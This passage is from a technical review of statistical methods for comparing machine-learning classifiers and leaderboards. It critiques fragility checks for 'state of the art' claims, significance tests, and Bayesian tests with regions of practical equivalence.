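On the SyntheticControl problem, the Kats library reached 65.7% accuracy while the other libraries averaged 98.1%. Kats would rank last there, just as it would on a problem where it trailed by a tenth of a point. Henderson and Fulcher traced the failure to Kats having no feature that measures the slope of a trend, which is the main difference between the classes in that problem. Across the study, 82.9% of the scores were within one standard deviation of the problem's mean.

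The scale still depends on which libraries are in the pool. When two libraries are compared, μ cancels, and the difference in their scores is the difference in accuracy divided by σ. If X beats Y by four points on one problem and loses by three on another, and σ is two points on both, the differences are +2 and −1.5, so X is ahead on average. Adding a library that fails badly on the first problem might raise σ there to ten points. X's gain there would shrink to 0.4, and Y would move ahead. Such changes can't alter the sign of a difference, but they can alter its weight in an average. The same applies to the standardised averages in *ScoringBench*.

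Henderson and Fulcher also compared each pair of libraries on each problem with the corrected t-test. They counted a p-value of 0.05 or more as a tie, and 85.3% of the comparisons were ties. They conclude that the libraries perform similarly overall.

The tie rate depends strongly on the significance test. Nadeau and Bengio's correction multiplies the variance by 1/30 plus the ratio of test to training examples. On FordB, where 82% of the examples are for training, a mean difference of about one standard deviation of the split-to-split differences is significant. On FreezerSmallTrain, 99% of the examples are for testing. If the splits keep that proportion, the difference has to be about 20 standard deviations to be significant, so a tie is almost certain. Demšar's objection to counting only significant wins also applies here.

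The reported win rates are also hard to reconcile with the tie rate. The three most successful libraries won 29.03%, 18.28% and 18.15% of their comparisons. Each library was in 620 comparisons, so those rates imply about 400 wins in total. But if 85.3% of all 1,860 comparisons were ties, only about 270 had a winner.

### Ten leaderboards

Oh's position paper at ICML 2026 is about the phrase "state of the art". At six major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025, between 20% and 53% of accepted papers used it in their abstracts, depending on the conference and year. Oh argues that the phrase implies more than the best mean score. Readers may also expect the lead to be meaningfully large, to hold on most tasks, and to survive small changes in the benchmark. Oh turned these expectations into three checks. For each pair of models, the winner is the one with the better mean score.

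- The effect size, Cohen's d, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across data sets. The winner fails if d is 0.2 or less.
- The win rate is the share of data sets on which the winner is ahead. It fails at 60% or less.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of data sets whose removal would cost the winner its lead. It fails at 20% or less.

For C4.5 with and without tuned m, d is 0.0155/0.0204 = 0.76 and the win rate is 10 of 14, or 71%. To find the breakdown point, we remove the data sets where the tuned version leads by the most, one at a time, starting with lymphography. Its total lead of 0.217 disappears after eight removals, so the breakdown point is 57%. The tuned version passes all three checks.

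Oh took the top 20 models from each of ten public rankings as they stood at the end of 2025 (14 models for the two rankings of forecasting models) and checked every pair. He calls a pair fragile if the winner fails at least one check.

| Leaderboard | Data sets | Mean d | Mean win rate (%) | Mean breakdown point (%) | Fragile pairs (%) | Pairs with p < 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU, language models | 57 | 0.53 | 70 | 39 | 39 | 75 |
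| Open VLM, images and text | 29 | 0.28 | 75 | 37 | 42 | 64 |
| LiveBench, language models | 21 | 0.51 | 64 | 35 | 44 | 49 |
| Open ASR, speech recognition | 8 | 0.40 | 64 | 34 | 46 | 9 |
| VBench, video generation | 16 | 0.40 | 63 | 29 | 54 | 36 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 0.28 | 60 | 30 | 58 | 38 |
| TabArena, more than two classes | 8 | 0.32 | 60 | 28 | 59 | 7 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 0.33 | 66 | 21 | 61 | 44 |
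| TSFM-Bench, forecasting, absolute error | 72 | 0.33 | 64 | 22 | 62 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, forecasting, squared error | 72 | 0.23 | 54 | 17 | 75 | 65 |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 52% were fragile. The rate was highest among the top-ranked models, where authors are most likely to claim the state of the art. On MMLU it was 53% for the top ten models and 20% for the top 60. The two forecasting rows cover the same models and data sets, but squaring the errors raised the rate from 62% to 75% because it gives more weight to a few data sets with large errors.

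The last column gives the share of pairs with a significant signed-rank test. This share largely follows the number of data sets and is lowest for the two leaderboards with eight. The fragility rate does not follow this share, and the two often conflict. On the squared-error forecasting table, the two shares add up to 139%, so at least 39% of pairs are both significant and fragile. On the speech leaderboard, at least 45% of pairs passed all three checks without a significant difference. The forecasting p-values are also too small, because the 72 data sets are 18 collections at four forecasting horizons each.

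### Are the checks too strict?

If the differences between two models are normally distributed, all three checks depend only on d. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a d of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% to 0.35, so a pair is fragile unless d is above 0.35. Oh's thresholds are then considerably stricter than the 0.2 that Cohen called a small effect, although he considers them lenient. In practice, the breakdown check mostly determines which pairs are fragile. On the squared-error table, 74.7% of pairs fail it, and the overall fragility rate is also 74.7%.

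Oh takes the 20% threshold for this check from robust statistics, where a breakdown point describes how much arbitrary contamination an estimator can tolerate. By that definition, every ranking by mean score has a breakdown point of zero, since one extreme score can change it. Oh instead counts how many of the winner's best data sets an opponent would have to delete to reverse the result. On MMLU, a model fails the check if deleting its 11 most favourable subjects out of 57 would do so, which is deliberate cherry-picking rather than the minor perturbation he has in mind.

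A d of 0.2 is a gap only a fifth as large as the variation between tasks, but he also describes it as slightly exceeding that variation. He defends the 60% win rate by comparing it with the 75% that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend, but their figure is the probability that one algorithm beats another when both are retrained on the same task, not a share of tasks.

The check on effect size misses some of the cases it should catch. For the TabArena regression tasks, Oh averaged the raw errors, which are in each data set's own units. If one data set out of 13 has much larger errors than the others and accounts for almost all of the difference, d is about 1/√13, or 0.28, whichever two models are compared. The mean d for those tasks is 0.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 between pairs. Almost every pair passes the check on effect size, but 55% fail the breakdown check, which is roughly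 what we would expect if removing the dominant data set left the order to chance. TabArena's leaderboard avoids this problem by using Elo ratings, so the fragility Oh found is in a ranking that TabArena's maintainers do not publish.

Oh responds to the charge that his thresholds are too strict mainly by arguing that the fragility rate stays high when he relaxes them. He writes that it remains above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient individual threshold, but in his own table, with the win-rate threshold lowered to 50%, the rate is below 50% on five leaderboards, including 35% on MMLU. Four were already below 50% at the original thresholds. Relaxing one threshold at a time is also a weak test, because the other two checks still catch most of the same pairs. Lowering the win-rate threshold changed nothing on the two leaderboards with eight data sets, where a win rate between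 50% and 60% is impossible.

Oh responds to the suggestion that benchmarks need more tasks by arguing that tasks within a benchmark resemble one another. He supports this with samples of the MMLU subjects, in which the fragility rate rose from 30% with seven subjects to 39% with all 57. But the three checks describe how the differences are distributed, and a larger sample only estimates that distribution better. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the winner's lead, because Oh picks the winner by its mean on the same data. If the differences are normal, two equally good models will show a d above 0.2 about 62% of the time with seven data sets and 14% of the time with 57. The fragility rate therefore rises partly because larger samples produce fewer chance leads, and the rise is not evidence that extra tasks are useless.

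He has a stronger answer to the objection that mean scores are enough for practical decisions. He accepts that the mean helps to identify good models, but points out that a model with the best average can still do badly on the task a particular user cares about. He asks authors to write "ranks first on this benchmark" where that is all they have shown, and to report win rates and effect sizes beside the claim. He does not require them to pass his checks, so this recommendation holds up even if his thresholds do not. Authors can compute both measures from the score table without new experiments, and neither depends on which other models are in the pool.

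### A margin chosen in advance

An effect size measures a difference relative to its variability, so a tiny but consistent gain can have a large d. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found models in the middle of the MMLU ranking that differed significantly although their accuracies were very close. It proposes testing whether one model leads by more than an indifference margin, δ, instead of whether the models differ at all. The researcher has to choose δ before seeing the results, and in units that mean the same on every data set.

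To use such a margin in the signed-rank test, the researcher subtracts δ from every difference before ranking. For C4.5, the 95% interval for the gain from tuning m ran from 0.003 to 0.0275 in AUC. The 14 data sets therefore provide evidence that tuning helps, but not that it helps by more than 0.01. Bayesian tests apply the same idea with a region of practical equivalence.

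## Objections to null-hypothesis testing and the Bayesian alternative

Eleven years after recommending the signed-rank test, Demšar joined Benavoli and two other colleagues in asking researchers to give it up. In *Time for a Change*, they argue that researchers want to know how probable it is that one classifier is better than another, and by how much, and that a significance test provides neither. They propose Bayesian tests, which combine a prior distribution, describing what is plausible before the experiment, with the data to produce a posterior distribution that gives such probabilities directly.

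### Four objections

A p-value is not the probability that two classifiers are equal. The tutorial quotes a paper whose authors treat a 90% confidence level as the probability that their method is better. Berrar raised the same objection in a 2022 survey of p-values in benchmark studies, and discussed a bound that shows how far apart the two numbers can be. For p below about 0.37, and for a wide range of alternatives, the data favour the alternative over the null hypothesis by a factor of at most

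1/(−e × p × ln p).

For p = 0.05 the factor is 2.5, so a researcher who began with even odds should still give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 29%. For the C4.5 example (p = 0.0085), the minimum probability is 10%.

The misreading does less harm when the question is which classifier is better. For a single data set, the tutorial gives a Bayesian version of the corrected t-test, which produces the same numbers as the ordinary test when the prior is flat. The probability that the apparent winner is the worse classifier is then half the two-sided p-value, which for AODE against naive Bayes on the anneal data set is 0.0003.

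The second complaint is that two classifiers are almost never exactly equal, so a test of equality will reject the null hypothesis given enough data sets. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, simulated two classifiers whose true differences centred on half a percentage point. With 50 data sets, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about a quarter of the simulations. In a real example, J48 and J48 graft behave almost identically, but the signed-rank p-value over 54 data sets is below 0.001. These rejections are correct because the classifiers do differ, and a rejection is evidence about which one is ahead, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to matter.

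A p-value also does not give the size of a difference. Naive Bayes and AODE differ with p-values of about 0.001 or less on both the ecoli and iris data sets. Across folds, the differences between the two classifiers range from −25 to +10 points on ecoli and only from −7 to 0 on iris. This is a good reason to report an estimate and an interval beside the p-value, but the Hodges–Lehmann method supplies both without Bayesian analysis.

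A large p-value does not show that two classifiers are equal. On the audiology data set the p-value is 0.62 and nearly all the differences are smaller than one point. On breast-cancer the p-value is 0.60, but the differences are spread much more widely. The Bayesian method adds a way to conclude that two classifiers are practically equivalent. The researcher declares a region of practical equivalence before the experiment. Benavoli and colleagues use differences of up to one percentage point of accuracy in either direction, and accept a conclusion if its posterior probability is above 95%.

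They applied this rule and the corrected t-test to ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 data sets, 540 comparisons in all.

| Bayesian verdict | t-test not significant | t-test significant |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier practically better | 0 | 142 |
| Practically equivalent | 74 | 6 |
| No decision | 267 | 51 |
| Total | 341 | 199 |

The Bayesian rule gives no winner in 57 of the 199 cases where the t-test is significant. It also finds equivalence in 80 cases, which the t-test cannot do. But 42 of those 80 compare J48 with J48 graft, and the rule reaches no decision in 59% of all comparisons. Audiology is one of the undecided cases, even though the tutorial uses it to show what the t-test misses.

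### Ritual, reassurance and description

Chris Drummond and Nathalie Japkowicz made a broader complaint in a 2010 paper whose title warns that statistical benchmarking is addictive. They argued that researchers follow fixed rules for choosing the score, the data sets and the test, and that reviewers look less critically at results obtained by those rules. Researchers could come to use a Bayesian test in the same routine way.

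In 2006, Demšar acknowledged that some statisticians wanted to abolish significance tests because people misinterpret them or rely on them too much. He replied that a test, done correctly and interpreted cautiously, gives some reassurance that a result is not random. He also wrote that a test should not decide whether a paper is published, and that an algorithm's other merits may matter more than a gain in predictive power. Most of the tutorial's objections are to uses of p-values that he had already warned against.

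Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues use the p-value only as a description. They see a case for dropping formal tests altogether but think this would be too big a step for many researchers. They add that Bayesian probabilities could replace the p-values in their matrix.

### How the Bayesian signed-rank test works

The Bayesian signed-rank test uses the observed differences to estimate the distribution of differences over all data sets of a given kind. The researcher first chooses r, the half-width of the region of practical equivalence.

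1. She computes the difference between classifiers A and B on each of the N data sets, z₁ to z_N, with positive values favouring B. She adds one artificial difference, z₀ = 0, which represents the prior.
2. She draws random weights w₀ to w_N that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (0.5, 1, …, 1), so on average every real data set has the same weight and the artificial one has half as much.
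3. For every ordered pair of differences, including each difference with itself, she multiplies the two weights. She adds the product to one of three totals, depending on the sum of the two differences.
4. She records which of the three totals is the largest.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and reports how often each total was the largest. The tutorial uses 150,000 draws.

The three totals are

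θ_l = sum of wᵢwⱼ over pairs with zᵢ + zⱼ < −2r

θ_e = sum of wᵢwⱼ over pairs with −2r ≤ zᵢ + zⱼ ≤ 2r

θ_r = sum of wᵢwⱼ over pairs with zᵢ + zⱼ > 2r.

In the paper by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, the second and third lines both begin with θ_e. The third should begin with θ_r, as it does in the tutorial.

Each set of weights describes one possible population of data sets, in which those like the i-th make up a share wᵢ. In that population, θ_r is the probability that the average difference on two randomly chosen data sets favours B by more than r. The test uses pairs because the Wilcoxon statistic R+ equals the number of positive pair averages. The Bayesian test does not assume that the differences are symmetrically distributed.

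The tutorial defines the final probabilities inconsistently. Its formula counts a draw for an outcome if that outcome's total is the largest of the three, but in its text the total must exceed the other two combined. A draw with totals of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 counts for the first outcome under the formula but for none under the text. The formula is correct, because the reported probabilities add up to 1.

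### Naive Bayes and AODE

The tutorial's main example compares naive Bayes with AODE on 54 data sets. AODE has the higher accuracy on 44, ties on two and loses on eight. Without the ties, the ranks of its losses add up to 162, compared with an expected 689 if the classifiers were interchangeable. This gives z = −4.8 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. AODE's mean gain is 1.9 points, but its median gain is 0.7.

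With a region of one point, AODE is practically better on 24 data sets and naive Bayes on three, and the other 27 fall within the region. The Bayesian signed-rank test gives a probability of 0.897 that AODE is practically better, 0.103 that the two are equivalent, and 0 that naive Bayes is better.

The figure of 0.897 is the probability that AODE has the largest of the three totals, which average about 0.57 for AODE, 0.40 for equivalence and 0.03 for naive Bayes over the draws. The probability that AODE will win by more than a point on the next data set is lower, closer to 24/54, or 44%.

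The tutorial also describes a Bayesian sign test, which adds up the weights of single differences instead of pairs of differences. On the same data it would favour equivalence, by about 69% to 31%, because more single differences lie within the region than beyond it on AODE's side. In the signed-rank version, AODE's largest wins, of up to 17 points, move the average of many pairs past one point.

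The result also depends on the width of the region. The middle row below comes from the tutorial, and the values in the other two are approximate, calculated from its published differences.

| Region (points) | AODE practically better | Practically equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | over 99% | under 1% |
| ±1 | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| ±2 | about 5% | about 95% |

### ROCKET and InceptionTime

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and a Bayesian test to compare two time-series classifiers, ROCKET and InceptionTime, on 108 data sets. ROCKET has more wins, 58 to 43, but the signed-rank p-value of 0.155 is not significant. The Bayesian test gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better, 17.3% that the two are practically equivalent, and 5.0% that InceptionTime is better.

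The two tests give similar evidence about the direction of the difference between ROCKET and InceptionTime. The p-value of 0.155 is not evidence that the classifiers are equal. If we treat half of it, 0.077, as the probability that ROCKET is worse, the odds in ROCKET's favour are about 12 to 1. The Bayesian odds are 77.7 to 5.0, or about 16 to 1. The Bayesian test also includes a third possibility, that the difference is too small to matter, and gives it a probability of about one sixth.

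The verdicts also agree, since 77.7% is below the 95% that the tutorial requires for a decision. Benavoli and colleagues derive that threshold from the losses assigned to a wrong decision and to no decision. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making none, the researcher should decide only when she is at least 95% sure. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold falls to 75%, and she should choose ROCKET. This is an advantage over a significance level, because the researcher can adjust the threshold to what is at stake.

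Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe the 77.7% as the probability that ROCKET would beat InceptionTime. As with AODE, that is too strong, because ROCKET won on only 54% of the data sets.

### A hierarchical model that uses every run

The Bayesian signed-rank test takes one difference per data set and ignores how precisely the researcher measured it. Dietterich made this criticism of all tests across data sets in 1998. The hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues addresses it by using the result of every cross-validation fold. It has three levels:

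- On data set i, the fold-by-fold differences vary around a true difference δᵢ, with a standard deviation specific to that data set and the correlation between folds that Nadeau and Bengio proposed.
- The true differences δ₁ to δ_N come from a Student distribution, which is bell-shaped but allows for outliers. Its centre is δ₀.
- Broad priors cover the centre, spread and tail weight of that distribution.

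A computer draws many values of these last three quantities from the posterior. For each draw, it calculates the probabilities that the difference on a new data set would fall to the left of the region, inside it or to the right, and records which is highest. The final probabilities therefore have the same meaning as in the Bayesian signed-rank test.

The model also improves the estimate for each data set by moving it towards the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In a simplified version, the estimate is

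w × (measured difference) + (1 − w) × (average difference), with w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true differences and σₙ is the standard error of the measurement. Suppose that the average difference is one point, σ₀ is two points, and the measured difference on some data set is five points. If σₙ is one point, the estimate is 4.2. On a small data set where σₙ is three points, it is 2.2. In a simulation with 50 data sets, shrinkage reduced the typical error from 1.9 points to 1.1.

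Corani and colleagues also simulated two classifiers with a median difference of zero and about 80% of the true differences inside the region. With 50 data sets, the model found them equivalent in about 70% of the simulations and never found either one better. The model had less power than the signed-rank test when the median difference was just outside the region, and about the same power when the difference exceeded two points. The simulations somewhat favor the model, because the simulated differences came from a Cauchy distribution, which is one of the Student distributions that the model assumes.

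The table shows signed-rank p-values and Bayesian results for five pairs of classifiers from the tutorial. Each Bayesian cell gives the probabilities that the first classifier is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the second is better.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p | Bayesian signed-rank | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes, AODE | 10⁻⁶ | 0 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0 / 0.28 / 0.72 |
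| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.00 / 0.96 / 0.04 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.077 | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.03 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| J48, J48 graft | < 0.001 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The comparison of AODE with hidden naive Bayes is the best argument for the Bayesian approach. The p-value of 0.654 doesn't settle whether the two classifiers differ, but both Bayesian tests show that they are practically equivalent. The difference between J48 and J48 graft, by contrast, is statistically significant but too small to matter.

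For AODE and J48, however, the two Bayesian tests disagree. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this to noise in the cross-validation results, which only the hierarchical model takes into account. The symmetry of the model's Student distribution may also contribute, because it prevents the model from representing a classifier that usually wins narrowly but sometimes by a wide margin. The signed-rank test can handle this pattern. Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model but recommend the signed-rank test where speed matters, since it takes less than a second and the model takes about three minutes. They write that almost 100% of the model's draws favor AODE over naive Bayes, but their table gives 72%.

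### Models of wins and comparisons of whole distributions

The tests above need differences on a common scale. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) uses only wins and losses. Each classifier i has a merit wᵢ, and the probability that i beats j on a data set is wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). Elo ratings rest on the same model, with merit equal to 10^(rating/400). The researcher can define the region of practical equivalence as a range of win probabilities, say from 45% to 55%, and use it for any score, including errors in dollars. A classifier that crashed on some data sets has fewer matches. Wainer also proposes a "local" region, which accounts for the noise in the cross-validation results when deciding whether a data set counts as a win.

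The model's estimates of two classifiers' merits, like their mean ranks, depend on which other classifiers are in the pool. The model also treats all matches as independent, although the matches on one data set come from the same k scores. If k classifiers are interchangeable, the difference between two classifiers' numbers of wins on a data set has a variance of k(k+1)/6, as for mean ranks, whereas independent matches would give k/2. The true variance is therefore (k+1)/3 times as large, a factor of two for five classifiers and almost six for the 16 in Wainer's largest example. The prior pulls the estimated merits closer together and may partly offset this, but the model's probabilities are likely to be overconfident in large pools.

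Christoph Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2022 to compare whole distributions of scores. In the simplest form, classifier A stochastically dominates B if A reaches every possible threshold on at least as large a share of data sets as B does, and some threshold on a larger share. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer A, however much she values each extra point. Their version also handles several criteria at once, such as accuracy and speed, and comes with a randomization test. However, many pairs have no winner. In the *MARS* example with 30 easy and ten hard data sets, neither A nor C dominates the other, because A reaches an accuracy of 0.9 on all 40 and C on only 30, but C reaches 0.951 on 30 and A on none.

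### Choosing the region

The Bayesian tests replace the 0.05 level with another convention, the region of practical equivalence. Corani and colleagues call one percentage point a sensible default and acknowledge that no width is uniquely correct. Wainer objects that the tutorial does not justify this default, although he had reached a similar figure in 2016 and half that figure in a later study. He points out that a gain of one point means little at an accuracy of 79% but is impressive at 98%, where it halves the errors. He knew of no proposed region for AUC, F1 or most other scores.

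Users have therefore chosen their own regions. *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019) uses half a point of accuracy. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020), which covers optimization algorithms, uses ±10 because the differences run up to 15,000. Choosing the region after looking at the differences invites the same abuse as choosing a significance level after looking at the p-value. In the table for AODE, changing the width from half a point to two points moves the verdict from one extreme to the other. The remedy is to fix the region in advance and report the result for several widths. Corani and colleagues recommend reporting several widths to anyone unsure of the limits.

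Frequentist tests can also use a region of practical equivalence. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) describes equivalence tests, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is larger than a chosen threshold, so a small p-value is evidence that the difference is too small to matter. For a region of ±0.01, an equivalence test must reject both the hypothesis that the difference is at or below −0.01 and the hypothesis that it is at or above +0.01. Corani and colleagues argue that running the signed-rank test twice, against +0.01 and against −0.01, cannot establish equivalence because two failures to reject prove nothing, but this objection does not apply to a test that requires two rejections. A researcher can claim equivalence at the 5% level if a 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the region, and a practical difference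 if a 95% interval lies wholly outside it. For C4.5 with and without tuned m, the 95% interval lies only partly inside a region of ±0.01 in AUC, so the comparison is undecided. The Bayesian signed-rank test on the same 14 differences is similarly inconclusive, giving a probability of about two thirds that tuning makes a practical difference.

### The prior and small samples

With many data sets, the prior has little effect. When Benavoli and colleagues set the prior's artificial difference z₀ to zero, plus infinity and minus infinity, the probability favoring AODE over naive Bayes stayed between 0.888 and 0.904.

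With few data sets, the choice of z₀ can decide the result. Suppose B beats A on every data set by more than 2r. If z₀ is zero, only the pairing of z₀ with itself counts as equivalence, so B's total is 1 − w₀². This is the largest total unless w₀ is above 0.71, which is very unlikely. The table compares the probability that B's total is the largest with the exact signed-rank p-value, and with the same probability when z₀ is infinitely far on A's side.

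| Data sets, all won by B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank p-value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| B practically better, z₀ = 0 | 96% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B practically better, z₀ favouring A | 73% | 83% | 93% | 95% |

With the default prior, two data sets are enough for a decision at the 95% threshold. If two classifiers are interchangeable but differ widely on each data set, one of them will win on all of three data sets a quarter of the time, and the test will then give a 99% probability that the winner is better. This happens because the estimated population contains only the differences already observed, plus the zero from the prior. With z₀ placed against the winner, the probability first passes 95% at six data sets, the same minimum as for the signed-rank test. Anyone using the Bayesian test on fewer than about ten data sets should therefore report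 the result with this less favourable prior.

False alarms are also possible with more data sets. When the region is small compared with the differences, the Bayesian probability for the leader is close to 1 minus the one-sided p-value. For hidden naive Bayes and J48, the two-sided p-value is 0.067 and the Bayesian probability is 0.966, almost exactly 1 − 0.067/2. The 95% rule then amounts to a two-sided test at the 0.10 level and would produce a winner in about 10% of comparisons between interchangeable classifiers. The region prevents this only if most of the true differences fall inside it, as in the simulations by Corani and colleagues.

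When testing many pairs of classifiers, the tutorial uses no correction for multiple comparisons and relies on the region of practical equivalence to limit false alarms. It suggests future work on a single model that covers all the classifiers and pulls their estimates together. Wainer replies that few people accept the region as a substitute for a correction, and that this approach would need an agreed region for every score. One advantage of leaving out the correction is that the result for a pair does not depend on which other classifiers are in the comparison.

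Like null-hypothesis tests, Bayesian tests assume that the data sets are independent draws from some population. Under the Dirichlet weights, two near-copies of one data set count as two observations, and if a researcher picked the data sets that suit her method, the posterior probability will be as misleading as the p-value. The hierarchical model averages over the uncertainty in the scores, which corrects for noise within data sets but not for a biased choice of data sets.

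### Uptake

In 2023, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues judged that Bayesian approaches had not been widely adopted, although free programs in R and Python had been available for years. Practice in 2026 looks much the same. *MARS*, *GraphNetz* and *Beyond IID* all recommend or apply ordinary significance tests. The idea of a margin has spread somewhat further than Bayesian methods have. Knopov and Shvai use non-Bayesian equivalence tests, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* builds its indifference margin into an ordinary test.
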